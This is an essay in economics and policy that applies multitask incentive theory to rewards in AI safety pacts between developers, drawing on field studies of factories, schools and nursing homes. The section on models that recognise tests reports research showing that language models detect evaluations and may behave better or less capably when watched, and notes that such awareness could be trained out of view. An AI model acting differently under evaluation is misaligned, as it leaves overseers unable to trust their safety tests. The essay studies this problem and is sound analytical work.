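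Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, build on this version. In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two goals, one well measured and one poorly measured, and knows things about each that the firm does not. Strong rewards make the manager use this knowledge, but also lead the manager to spend more on whatever easily raises the measures. The firm does best by hiring someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the firm itself does. It can then reward the well-measured goal strongly and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the other.

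Birch cannot appoint Alder's managers, but a pact can choose its members. The result also qualifies the earlier conclusion that careful developers have the most to lose from a strong reward for reports. If additional searching becomes less valuable as the total grows, a developer that already searches more than Birch would ask can give some up with little loss, while one that never searches has nothing to give up. The reward does the most damage at a developer between these two, which does a useful amount of searching but has none to spare.

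### Matching the remedy to the failure

Noise enters the formula through r·s², as it did in equation (7):

a = (f·g) / (|g|² + r·s²)

In the case with reporting and searching but no gaming, if r·s² is 1, the best reward is 0.5 and the share of the surplus is a quarter, both the same as in the gaming case. So the formula gives Birch the same answer for a noisy count as for a gamed one, but different repairs help with noise and with gaming. The table compares averaging four independent readings of the same work with a check that halves the amount gaming adds to the count.

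| Repair | Noisy count: best reward and share of surplus | Gamed count: best reward and share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 25% | 0.5, 25% |
| Average of four readings | 0.8, 40% | 0.5, 25% |
| Check that halves the return to gaming | 0.5, 25% | 0.8, 40% |

Neither repair can raise the share above half, because the count still leaves out searching. To go higher, Birch needs another measure that covers searching. If the count were free of noise and gaming, adding even a noisy grade for searching (r·s² = 1) would raise the share from 50% to 75%.

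For large developers with risk aversion r close to zero, noise does little harm, but distortion and gaming do as much harm as they would for any other developer. Drafters with a limited budget for improving their measures should therefore usually cover what the measures leave out and make them harder to inflate before paying for more precise counting.

### Which failure dominates in each proxy

Most safety proxies suffer from noise, distortion and gaming, but one of these is usually the worst. The table classifies five proxies that a pact might use.

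| Safety proxy | Main failure | How it arises | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark scores | Distortion | Scores rise as models become more capable | Comparing models of similar capability |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Gaming | Weak testing, or a model that recognises the test, gives a reassuring result | Realistic or undisclosed tests run by outsiders |
| Published safety frameworks | Gaming | A vague document satisfies the duty | Commitments specific enough to be broken |
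| Red-team hours | Distortion | A routine hour counts as much as an inventive one | Recording which risks the testers covered and what they found |
| Incident counts | Noise | Serious incidents are rare | Longer periods and pooled records |

*Incident counts* are a noisy measure of care when accidents are rare. Suppose that a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance. If Birch thinks Alder is equally likely to be either, a year without an accident raises the probability that Alder is careful to only 52%. A careless developer would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without an accident. In principle, the noise would not matter if the developer were indifferent to risk, because it would accept a huge penalty for the rare accident. In practice, the penalty would have to match the harm, and for a catastrophe it could exceed everything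 the developer owns.

Counting minor incidents and near misses provides more data but allows gaming, because a developer can lower the count by not looking for incidents or not reporting them. Searching for unknown failures would raise the count, so a reward for low numbers would penalize Alder for searching.

*Red-team hours* are the time spent attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Like the share of computing power that a developer spends on safety, they measure what goes into the work. Baker's example of private knowledge applies closely, since the testers often know which lines of attack are worth trying and which have already failed many times. A reward per hour is the same for both. Alder could also pad the hours. Time sheets and spot checks would catch some of that, but time sheets can't show whether the testers chose their attacks well.

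### Benchmark scores and "safetywashing"

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions used to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measured a model's general capability. If they did, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

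The team collected results for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score designed to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71% for the chat models. They then measured how closely the chat models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse on the benchmark. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team treated anything under 40% as low.

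| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

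Some safety benchmarks were therefore as closely tied to capability as the ability tests were to one another. The results also depended on small choices of method. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one score had a correlation of 20% with accuracy and the other 95.5%. They note that the second method may work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but across different models it mostly tracks accuracy. A pact that used the second method to rank Alder against Birch would mostly reward whichever had the more accurate model.

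Suppose that a benchmark score rises by 2 for each unit of capability work and by 1 for each unit of safety research, and that the parties to a pact value only the safety research. In Baker's terms, the value of each kind of effort is f = (0, 1) and its effect on the score is g = (2, 1). The best reward is then 0.2 per point of score, and it captures 20% of the possible surplus. For every unit of safety research, the reward also produces two units of capability work, which the parties may have wanted to slow down. Adding questions or test runs would not help. The parties could instead reward only the part of the score that a model's capability does not predict.

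A correlation across models does not directly show what a developer's effort would do, so these weights are illustrations rather than estimates. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. Ren and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind reported results from one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and BBQ's creators had clearly presented it as a contrast to the questions that test for bias.

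The same benchmarks might produce different correlations today, because the strongest models the team lists, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are several generations old. The method is still useful, and the team recommended that creators of new safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability. Researchers have since built tests that try to separate safety from capability, such as MASK (2025), which scores a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. But studies in 2025 and 2026 drew attention to another problem that affects even well-designed tests.

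### Models that recognise tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something harmful, such as helping a user attack a computer network. Alder can get a reassuring result by giving the model few attempts or poor tools. It can also get one unintentionally, if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better, or less capably, as a result. In both cases the measure improves without any reduction in the danger.

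Evidence from 2025 showed that models could often tell when they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Larger models were better at detecting tests, and the improvement followed a regular curve.

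Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied both the internal activity of models and what they write. For each of six open-weight models, they compared the internal activity produced by prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference as a detector of test-like prompts. They then tried the detector on 100 real conversations and 100 questions from MASK. At each model's best layer, it ranked a random MASK question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

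But the models rarely mentioned being tested. The team generated 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The detector's reading for a question also correlated only weakly with whether the answer mentioned a test (below 0.19 for every model). However, when the team artificially strengthened the internal signal, the models they tried this on became more likely to write about being tested.

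These results suggest that a pact rule requiring models to seldom mention being tested could be worse than no rule. A developer could game it by training a model to stop mentioning tests while leaving its ability to recognise them intact. Evaluators would then lose one of their few warning signs.

The study has limits as evidence about gaming. The six models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The detector may also partly pick up on the many differences between real conversations and test questions other than whether they are real. Most importantly, Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the models behaved more safely when the internal signal was strong. The practical damage is clearer in a case they cite from a 2026 Anthropic document. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model said so often it was being tested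 that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Suppose models get better at recognising tests as they grow. Let h be the amount by which recognising the test raises the score, compared with 1 for honest safety work, so that f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, h). Baker's formula then gives a best reward of 1/(1 + h²), and the share of the possible surplus is half of that. As h rises from 0.5 to 2, the best reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the share falls from 40% to 10%. If a pact fixed its reward for good test results at a level suited to today's models, that reward could become too strong as models grew, even if the tests stayed the same.

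### Published safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish documents setting out how they would manage severe risks, including the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. Even so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

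*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The frameworks scored low compared with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. The study found that the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

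A reward for publishing a safety framework would be as large for vague text as for a precise commitment. Vague text is also easier to write and, more importantly, safer for the company, because nobody can show that it broke a vague promise. The wording matters more now that lawmakers have begun to build reporting duties around these frameworks. To reduce gaming, a pact would need to specify what a framework must contain, such as a named test, a numerical threshold and the action that follows if a model crosses it.

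### Were visible duties met more often?

Multitask theory predicts that companies will put more effort into duties that others can see and reward. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023 look like a natural test, because they mixed visible duties, such as reporting what a model can do, with hidden ones, such as guarding against theft by employees.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on these commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreeing on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and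 Apple lowest, at 13%.

The results seem to fit the theory. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and 15 reported unsuitable uses. But the average score for protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, was only 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% matches the company scores it lists.) Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

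But the researchers gave a point only when they found public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well without publicizing it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof, and that revealing too much about security could weaken it. Hidden duties would have scored low even if companies had worked as hard on them as on visible ones, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about effort.

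Comparing indicators within one commitment is more informative. Every company met the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Only 44% showed that they belonged to a forum that actually shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic, 12.5% of the companies, showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Only those two also showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments. Joining a forum and testing models were common, but the more demanding versions of these duties were rare. Some of the missing work may have happened in private, but a company would have had little reason to hide that its testers had covered every listed risk.

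Other results go against the simple prediction. Companies scored an average of 34% for offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and half scored zero, even though this duty is highly visible and works only if people hear about it. None of the 16 companies satisfied the indicator for helping citizens to understand AI, which is also done in public. Wang and colleagues suggest that market forces explain why every company reported capabilities, which help to sell a product. Inviting strangers to find faults has less commercial appeal. Companies seem to need both an audience that can see them perform a duty and some reason to please that audience.

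Wang and colleagues compare their review with an earlier one by *MIT Technology Review*, which relied on what companies told a journalist rather than on published documents. Six of the first seven signatories replied. The earlier review found evidence of red-teaming and of watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, but less evidence of information sharing or of reporting by outsiders. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, which suggests that their scores do not merely reflect which documents they happened to find, although companies controlled the evidence in both cases.

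Neither review can show whether the visible duties drew effort away from the hidden ones, because that would require knowing how much hidden work each company did before and after it made its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within six months of a commitment, stating what they did to fulfil it and whether they changed anything as a result. Companies could game these reports by describing old work in new terms to raise their scores. Evaluators with lasting access inside a company would be better placed to notice that, and to see whether the people who wrote the report had stopped doing other work.

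## Evidence from factories, schools and clinics

Researchers can detect diversion only by measuring work that the principal does not measure. The reviews of AI companies' voluntary commitments could not do this. Economists have had more success in factories, schools and health care, where they can inspect finished goods themselves or give pupils a second exam. They have found clear diversion in some settings and none in others.

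### Quantity bonuses in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5% of the goods and did not record who had made them. The factories therefore measured each worker's speed but not their care. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and recorded who had made it.

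A session usually lasted three days. On the first day, everyone worked as normal. On the second, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The target was about 24% above average output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of normal pay. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

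The bonus raised hourly output by 16% compared with the encouraging letter, but it also led to more mistakes. Workers made 0.9% of the mistakes they could have made on normal days, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. When Hong and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers, the letter had no significant effect on mistakes, while the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms. As a result, going from no mistakes to one counts as an enormous proportional increase. They found the same pattern with the plain rate.

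The extra output more than made up for the extra defects. If a worker makes 100 clocks an hour, 1.2% of them faulty, and the bonus changes this to 116 clocks, 1.6% of them faulty, the factory gets about 15 more good clocks and 0.7 more faulty ones each hour. Apart from the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if one faulty clock does more harm than about 23 good clocks do good. That is unlikely for clocks, but one missed failure in an AI model could easily do more harm than 23 evaluation reports do good.

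The fall in quality came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who normally earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, increased their output by only 3.7%, and their defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues report the same contrast in their 2018 published version. They suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could.

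The two-task model adds a less comforting explanation. A piece rate rewards speed but not care, so these workers had a reason to cut corners long before the study, and they may already have been taking too little care for the bonus to reduce it much. The comparison is also less reliable than the one between bonus and letter, because the factories had chosen how to pay their workers and made different products.

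Unrewarded work also seems to have declined less when someone could observe it. Hossain and List had earlier offered quantity bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

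### Teachers and tests

Holmström and Milgrom's example of teachers who drill pupils for the test has led to several experiments. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) evaluated a two-year programme in 100 Kenyan primary schools. A Dutch charity randomly selected 50 of the schools and offered their teachers prizes if pupils did well on government exams or improved on earlier results. The prizes were goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21–43% of a teacher's monthly pay, and 24 of the 50 schools won prizes each year. To stop teachers from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave a very low score to any enrolled pupil who missed an exam.

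By the second year, the schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) About two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. The rest came from higher marks, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the government exams. The estimated gain was close to zero on a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the gains on the two exams differed.

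Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often, and the dropout rate did not change. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they were assigning more homework because of the programme, but pupils reported no increase. The organisers disqualified one school for the first year because it had colluded with exam monitors to help its pupils cheat.

The Kenyan results show distortion rather than diversion. The prizes encouraged whatever raised scores under the prize formula, but Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in the outcomes that the formula left out. Teachers were missing about a fifth of school days before the programme, so they could probably add exam preparation without taking time from anything else.

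American schools provide stronger evidence of gaming. Chicago's school system held back low-scoring pupils and put their schools and teachers on probation. Brian Jacob's 2005 study, as Glewwe and colleagues summarise it, found that scores rose, but mostly in the skills that the high-stakes exam tested. Some schools also raised their scores by placing more pupils in special education. Jacob and Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did so.

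Koretz estimated that a Kentucky programme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. Figlio and Winicki found that some Virginia school districts put more calories in lunches on important test days.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found a very different result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They ran a randomised trial in government-run rural primary schools, where teachers earned bonuses when their pupils' scores improved on independently run tests. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to a Marginal Revolution blog post, also titled *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). Some schools received bonuses for individual teachers, others a group bonus, and others an unconditional grant or extra teacher. The rest were the control group.

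After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the control group by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in subjects that earned no bonus, and on both routine questions and those that tested understanding. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no adverse consequences, and the bonus schools did better than schools that received extra resources of similar value. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, teachers taught harder and more effectively when they were at school, but did not attend more often.

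The gains in the other subjects may mean that the duties were complements, since a child who reads better can learn more in every lesson. Glewwe and colleagues raise the less favourable possibility that pupils carried over exam techniques from the rewarded tests, since some of the questions were multiple choice. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, later reported that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language. Exam technique alone is unlikely to explain gains that large, but they are in the rewarded subjects, so they do not show directly what happened in the other subjects.

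### Public scores and bonuses in health care

Nursing homes offer a test of whether whole organisations divert effort towards what is measured. In April 2002, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes began publishing scores for some aspects of care at homes in six states, and in November it did so nationwide. Nobody paid the homes for better scores, but Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that consumer demand became sensitive to the scores, so a home could gain by raising them.

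Government inspectors were already checking each home on about 190 aspects of quality, most of which the published scores did not cover, so Lu could track the unpublished aspects too. The published scores improved while the unpublished aspects got worse, and Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the staff or other resources that affect quality. Lu concluded that the homes had shifted effort toward the published measures without necessarily improving overall.

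A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, compares changes in the six states with those in states where publication had not started, using 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%, and the share confined to bed also fell. The other three published measures in the analysis barely changed. Meanwhile, inspectors issued about 1.2 more citations for substandard quality per visit.

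The additional citations were for residents' quality of life and the home's administration. Citations for unpublished aspects of care hardly changed. Lu suggests that some of this care involved the same work as the published measures, while quality of life and administration competed with them for staff. A reward can therefore divert effort from one unmeasured duty without affecting another. If Alder were paid for evaluation reports, it might keep working on tools for examining models but do less open-ended search.

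The companion paper also tested whether nonprofit homes protect work that families cannot easily see, as some economic theories predict. Nonprofits had fewer citations overall, but they shifted quality towards the published measures as much as for-profit homes did. Nonprofits that got more of their revenue from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects. A developer's charitable purpose or good record therefore gives little assurance that it will resist a strong reward. However, Lu warns that overall quality did not necessarily fall, because the published aspects may matter most to residents' health. The comparison also covers only the first few months.

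In *Can You Get What You Pay For*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) studied what happened when a large health insurer began paying groups of doctors in California for performance on some aspects of care. Mullen and colleagues compared rewarded and unrewarded care before and after the change, and against a control group, and found neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption.

This is only weak evidence that rewards do not divert effort from other work, because a reward that does little to increase the measured work has little chance to displace anything else. Lu draws on the same study to argue that organisations may ignore a reward when the measure is costly to improve or patients care little about it. Some of the groups' other work may also have appeared in the published performance reports that the researchers used, which would give doctors a reason to maintain it.

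### What happens when the reward stops

Hong and colleagues' experiment offers a small piece of evidence on whether lost work returns when drafters weaken a reward that was too strong. Half of the workers had the bonus first and lost it the next day. After losing it, they still produced about 8% more than on a normal day, but their defect rate was not significantly different from normal. Care seems to have recovered almost immediately. But packing a clock carefully takes no preparation, whereas Alder might need years to rebuild a team that knew how to search for unknown failures.

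Quebec tested a weaker reward on a larger scale when it let doctors switch from fees for each service to mixed pay, which combines a fixed sum with lower fees. Hong and colleagues list Dumont and colleagues' 2008 study of this reform among those that give the theory some support.

Ending a reward can also end the measured gains. In the year after the Kenyan prizes stopped, the schools that had competed for them scored no better on the prize formula than the others. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improved several core aspects of their care around an inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection was over. The resulting ratings still predicted which homes were better, but probably not how good the homes were on an ordinary day. A pact that relies on yearly audits could have the same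 problem. Developers would find it harder to prepare for evaluators who are always present.

### Where diversion appears

The table compares the main studies.

| Setting | Reward | Measured work | Unmeasured work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian factories, flat-wage workers (Hong and colleagues) | Bonus of about 40% of pay | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% |
| Fujian factories, piece-rate workers (Hong and colleagues) | Bonus under the same formula | Output up 3.7% | No significant change |
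| Kenyan schools (Glewwe and colleagues) | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's pay | Prize formula up 0.22 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Indian schools (Muralidharan and Sundararaman) | Bonuses for higher test scores | Maths up 0.27 and language up 0.17 standard deviations | Gains in subjects without a bonus |
| US nursing homes (Lu) | Public scores that influence demand | Two of five scores improved | About 1.2 more citations per inspection |
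| California medical groups (Mullen and colleagues) | Payments from an insurer | No major improvement | No notable disruption |

*Substitution* between the duties explains these differences best. A worker who hurries has less time to check each clock, and a nurse who is helping a resident to walk cannot also organise activities, but teaching a child to read can help with history and science. In equation (7), C12 is positive for the worker and the nurse and negative for the teacher. Alder's reporting and searching both need the same scarce experts, so they probably resemble the factory work more than the Indian lessons, except when evaluations produce tools or data for the searchers.

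The effect of *reward strength* is less clear. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, another paper on the Indian trial, reports that bonuses averaged 3% of annual pay, which is about 36% of a month's pay. The Kenyan prizes averaged about 15% of a month's pay a year across winning and losing schools. The larger of these two rewards therefore had the better side effects. In Fujian, the bonus was about 40% of the day's pay, and workers could earn more of it within the hour by taking less care. Jacob and Levitt's finding that small changes in incentives affect cheating also suggests that low-powered rewards are not automatically safe.

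*Slack*, or spare capacity, lets an agent put more effort into one task without taking it from another. Kenyan teachers had plenty of slack, and so, it seems, did the flat-wage workers in Fujian. The encouraging letter alone raised the Fujian workers' output by 21%, yet they were the ones whose quality fell under the bonus. An agent with slack doesn't need to divert effort, but will still do so if that is the easiest way to earn more. Leading AI developers probably have few idle safety experts, so Alder would have little slack.

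Agents gain less from narrow effort when the measure is broad. Kenya's government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, and coaches could teach pupils to guess instead of leaving blanks. On a separate English test, pupils in the programme did better on the harder multiple-choice questions but showed no significant gain on fill-in questions. The Indian tests included questions on concepts as well as routine exercises, which made coaching less useful. A payment that covered only a fixed list of known hazards would be closer to the Kenyan exam than to the Indian tests.

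Hong and colleagues emphasize visibility most. They recommend that a principal who cannot pay for a duty should at least observe how well the agent performs it, and perhaps publish the results. Inspectors in the nursing homes did observe the unpublished duties, but quality still fell. Families could look up the citations, but they had trouble comparing homes. Visibility seems to protect a duty only if observers can understand what they see and act on it. Lu (2023) testified to the US Senate that in 2008 the agency introduced a five-star rating that relies heavily on the inspectors' citations, which gave homes a reason to care about them.

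Agents can also respond differently to the same reward. Fryer and Holden, whose study Hong and colleagues cite, paid students for good academic results and found harmful side effects among low achievers but not high achievers. So an average effect close to zero across a pact could hide serious diversion of effort by one member.

### From workers to companies

Most of the evidence for or against diversion concerns individuals or small groups of teachers. Only the studies of nursing homes and medical groups examine how larger organisations respond, and their results conflict. They show that an organisation can divert effort much as a worker does, but there are too few of them to predict how often this happens. The percentages from Fujian cannot be used to estimate how many searchers Alder would move.

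Companies have options that workers lack. Alder can hire more people when a reward makes reporting profitable, which would reduce diversion. Its managers can also calculate what a report earns and transfer 30 people at once, which could make diversion faster and more complete than when each worker decides how carefully to pack a clock. The nursing homes had both options, and Lu found that hidden quality still fell even though they did not cut resources.

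The factory workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off opportunity, while AI developers would expect to deal with one another for years. A long relationship gives an agent more reason to protect its reputation for unrewarded work, provided that others eventually learn about that work. It also gives the agent time to learn what earns the reward. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, after teachers had seen the prizes awarded. A pact's first year could therefore look better than later years.

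The most important difference between these settings and AI development is the harm that neglect can cause. Researchers in the field studies could count defects, exam marks and citations, which occur often enough to average over many workers, pupils or homes. A missed failure in an advanced AI model may be very rare and very harmful, and there are only a handful of leading developers to compare. If paying developers for reports weakened their search for failures, the decline might not appear in any statistic before an accident.

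Hong and colleagues could detect the loss of quality because inspectors checked every item and there was a record of each worker's normal performance. Drafters of a pact could at least create a similar baseline by having evaluators record, before any payments start, how many people at each developer are searching for unknown failures and what they are working on.

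## From an employer and a worker to rival developers

The Fujian packers, the Kenyan teachers and the American nursing homes all answered to someone else, whether an employer, a charity or a regulator. Alder and Birch are rivals that have agreed to reward each other. The case for keeping those rewards weak rests on four claims:

1. Outsiders cannot verify some of the work that makes AI safer.
2. Verifiable and unverifiable safety work compete for the same people and computing power.
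3. Developers do some of the unverifiable work without a reward.
4. A reward for the verifiable work changes how developers divide their resources.

If all four claims are true, a strong reward for evaluation reports will leave fewer people searching for unknown failures. That isn't enough to determine how strong the reward should be, because the extra reports might be worth more than the lost searching. Whether they are depends largely on what a developer gives up to produce them.

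### Can outsiders verify enough?

A pact between developers may not need proof that would satisfy a court. If Birch's engineers hear that Alder has cut back its search for failures, Birch can respond without proving it, for example by sharing less of its own research or leaving the pact. Long-term business partners often deal with poor work this way, and members of a pact could do the same to enforce duties that nobody can measure.

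But Birch is a competitor, so it would sometimes like an excuse to stop keeping a burdensome promise, and a suspicion about Alder is a convenient one. Alder could not prove that its search was thorough, so it would have no defence. If members want the pact to survive such accusations, they need an outside party whose findings they all accept, which again raises the question of what that party can establish.

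Embedded evaluators could count the searchers and read their notes, but a team that finds nothing in a year may have been careless or may have had a safe model. Outsiders could therefore grade the search, but only roughly. In the two-task model, even a rough grade for searching lets Birch reward reports more strongly. The case for weak rewards weakens as evaluators get better at judging the search, so a pact could reasonably start with weak rewards and strengthen them later.

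### What the reward draws from

Alder's testers and searchers come from the same small group of experts, and in the original story each additional report took a year of one person's time away from searching. But leading developers also put a great deal of staff time and computing power into *capability work*, which makes their models more powerful. If reports were rewarded, developers might take the resources for them from capability work instead of from searching.

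Suppose a developer divides 100 units of resources among measured safety work, unmeasured safety work and capability work, in proportion to how much it values each. (This division is best if the benefit of spending one more unit on any use equals the developer's value for that use divided by the amount it already spends there.) The values are 10, 10 and 80, so it spends 10, 10 and 80 units. A pact then offers a reward that doubles the value of measured safety work to 20. The values now add up to 110, so the developer spends 100 × 20/110, or about 18.2 units, on measured safety work.

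The table compares this with a developer whose leaders have fixed the safety budget at 20 units, so that the reward affects only how safety managers divide those 20.

| Case | Measured safety | Unmeasured safety | Capability work | All safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Reward, one shared budget | 18.2 | 9.1 | 72.7 | 27.3 |
| Reward, safety budget fixed at 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 80 | 20 |

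When capability and safety work share one budget, total safety work rises by more than a third and unmeasured safety work falls by about a tenth. For every nine units of measured work that the reward adds, the developer gives up eight units of capability work and one of unmeasured safety work. With a fixed safety budget, each added unit of measured work replaces one unit of unmeasured work, so the total does not change and unmeasured work falls by a third.

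The same reward can therefore help in one company and do harm in another. Suppose a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times a unit of measured work, and ignore the value of the lost capability work. With a shared budget, the reward adds measured work worth 8.2 and removes unmeasured work worth 2.7, a net gain of 5.5. With a fixed safety budget, it adds 3.3 and removes 10, a net loss of 6.7.

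Real developers probably fall somewhere in between, depending on the resource. They can easily move computing power, because the same chips can train a new model or test an old one, but an engineer who makes training faster cannot quickly learn to find the ways models deceive their users. A reward for evaluations that mostly need computing power would do less harm to the search than one for evaluations that need many hours from the best experts.

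A company can also get around its resource limits by hiring. If the developer in the example added ten units of staff and equipment, it could spend 20 units on measured safety work and still spend 10 and 80 on its other work. But if Alder hires its new testers from Birch's search team, the pact as a whole loses searchers, even though Alder's own search is unaffected. Hiring helps the pact only when the recruits come from outside safety research, and they may need years of training.

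The reward might also change very little. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics, covering school grades, blood donations, games and work. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, the average effect of pay on performance was close to zero in field experiments and weak even in the laboratory. The effect differed only slightly between types of task, so large positive and negative effects cancelling out does not easily explain the low average. These studies concern individuals, and a company with a finance department may respond more reliably to a payment than a student or a blood donor does. Still, a pact's drafters should not assume that a modest reward will produce many more reports.

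A modest reward could also reach the wrong people. A payment of $1 million per report is tiny beside a developer's computing contracts, but it might interest the head of a safety team if the team kept the money. The head can reassign only the team's own people, so the reports would have to come out of a fixed safety budget, where each additional report displaces the most searching. A reward large enough to reach the company's leaders would be more likely to draw resources from capability work. A modest reward therefore does less damage in total than a large one, but possibly more per report.

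Holmström and Milgrom modelled an employee who can do private business in working hours. An employer can encourage work by rewarding it or by forbidding some of the private business. In their model, the employer should forbid more when the employee's work is hard to measure and reward. They therefore expect a salesperson on commission to have more freedom for personal activities than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. In a safety pact, capability work corresponds to private business. Members could hardly forbid it, but limiting it could free resources for safety without favouring reports over searching.

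### Do developers search without a reward?

A reward can displace unpaid searching only if developers would otherwise do some. They have one good reason to, because they own much of what an accident would damage. Holmström and Milgrom use ownership to explain why independent contractors tend to face strong incentives and employees weak ones. A driver paid per delivery has little reason to look after a van that the firm owns. A driver who owns the van pays for the wear, so the firm can offer a high rate per delivery without encouraging neglect.

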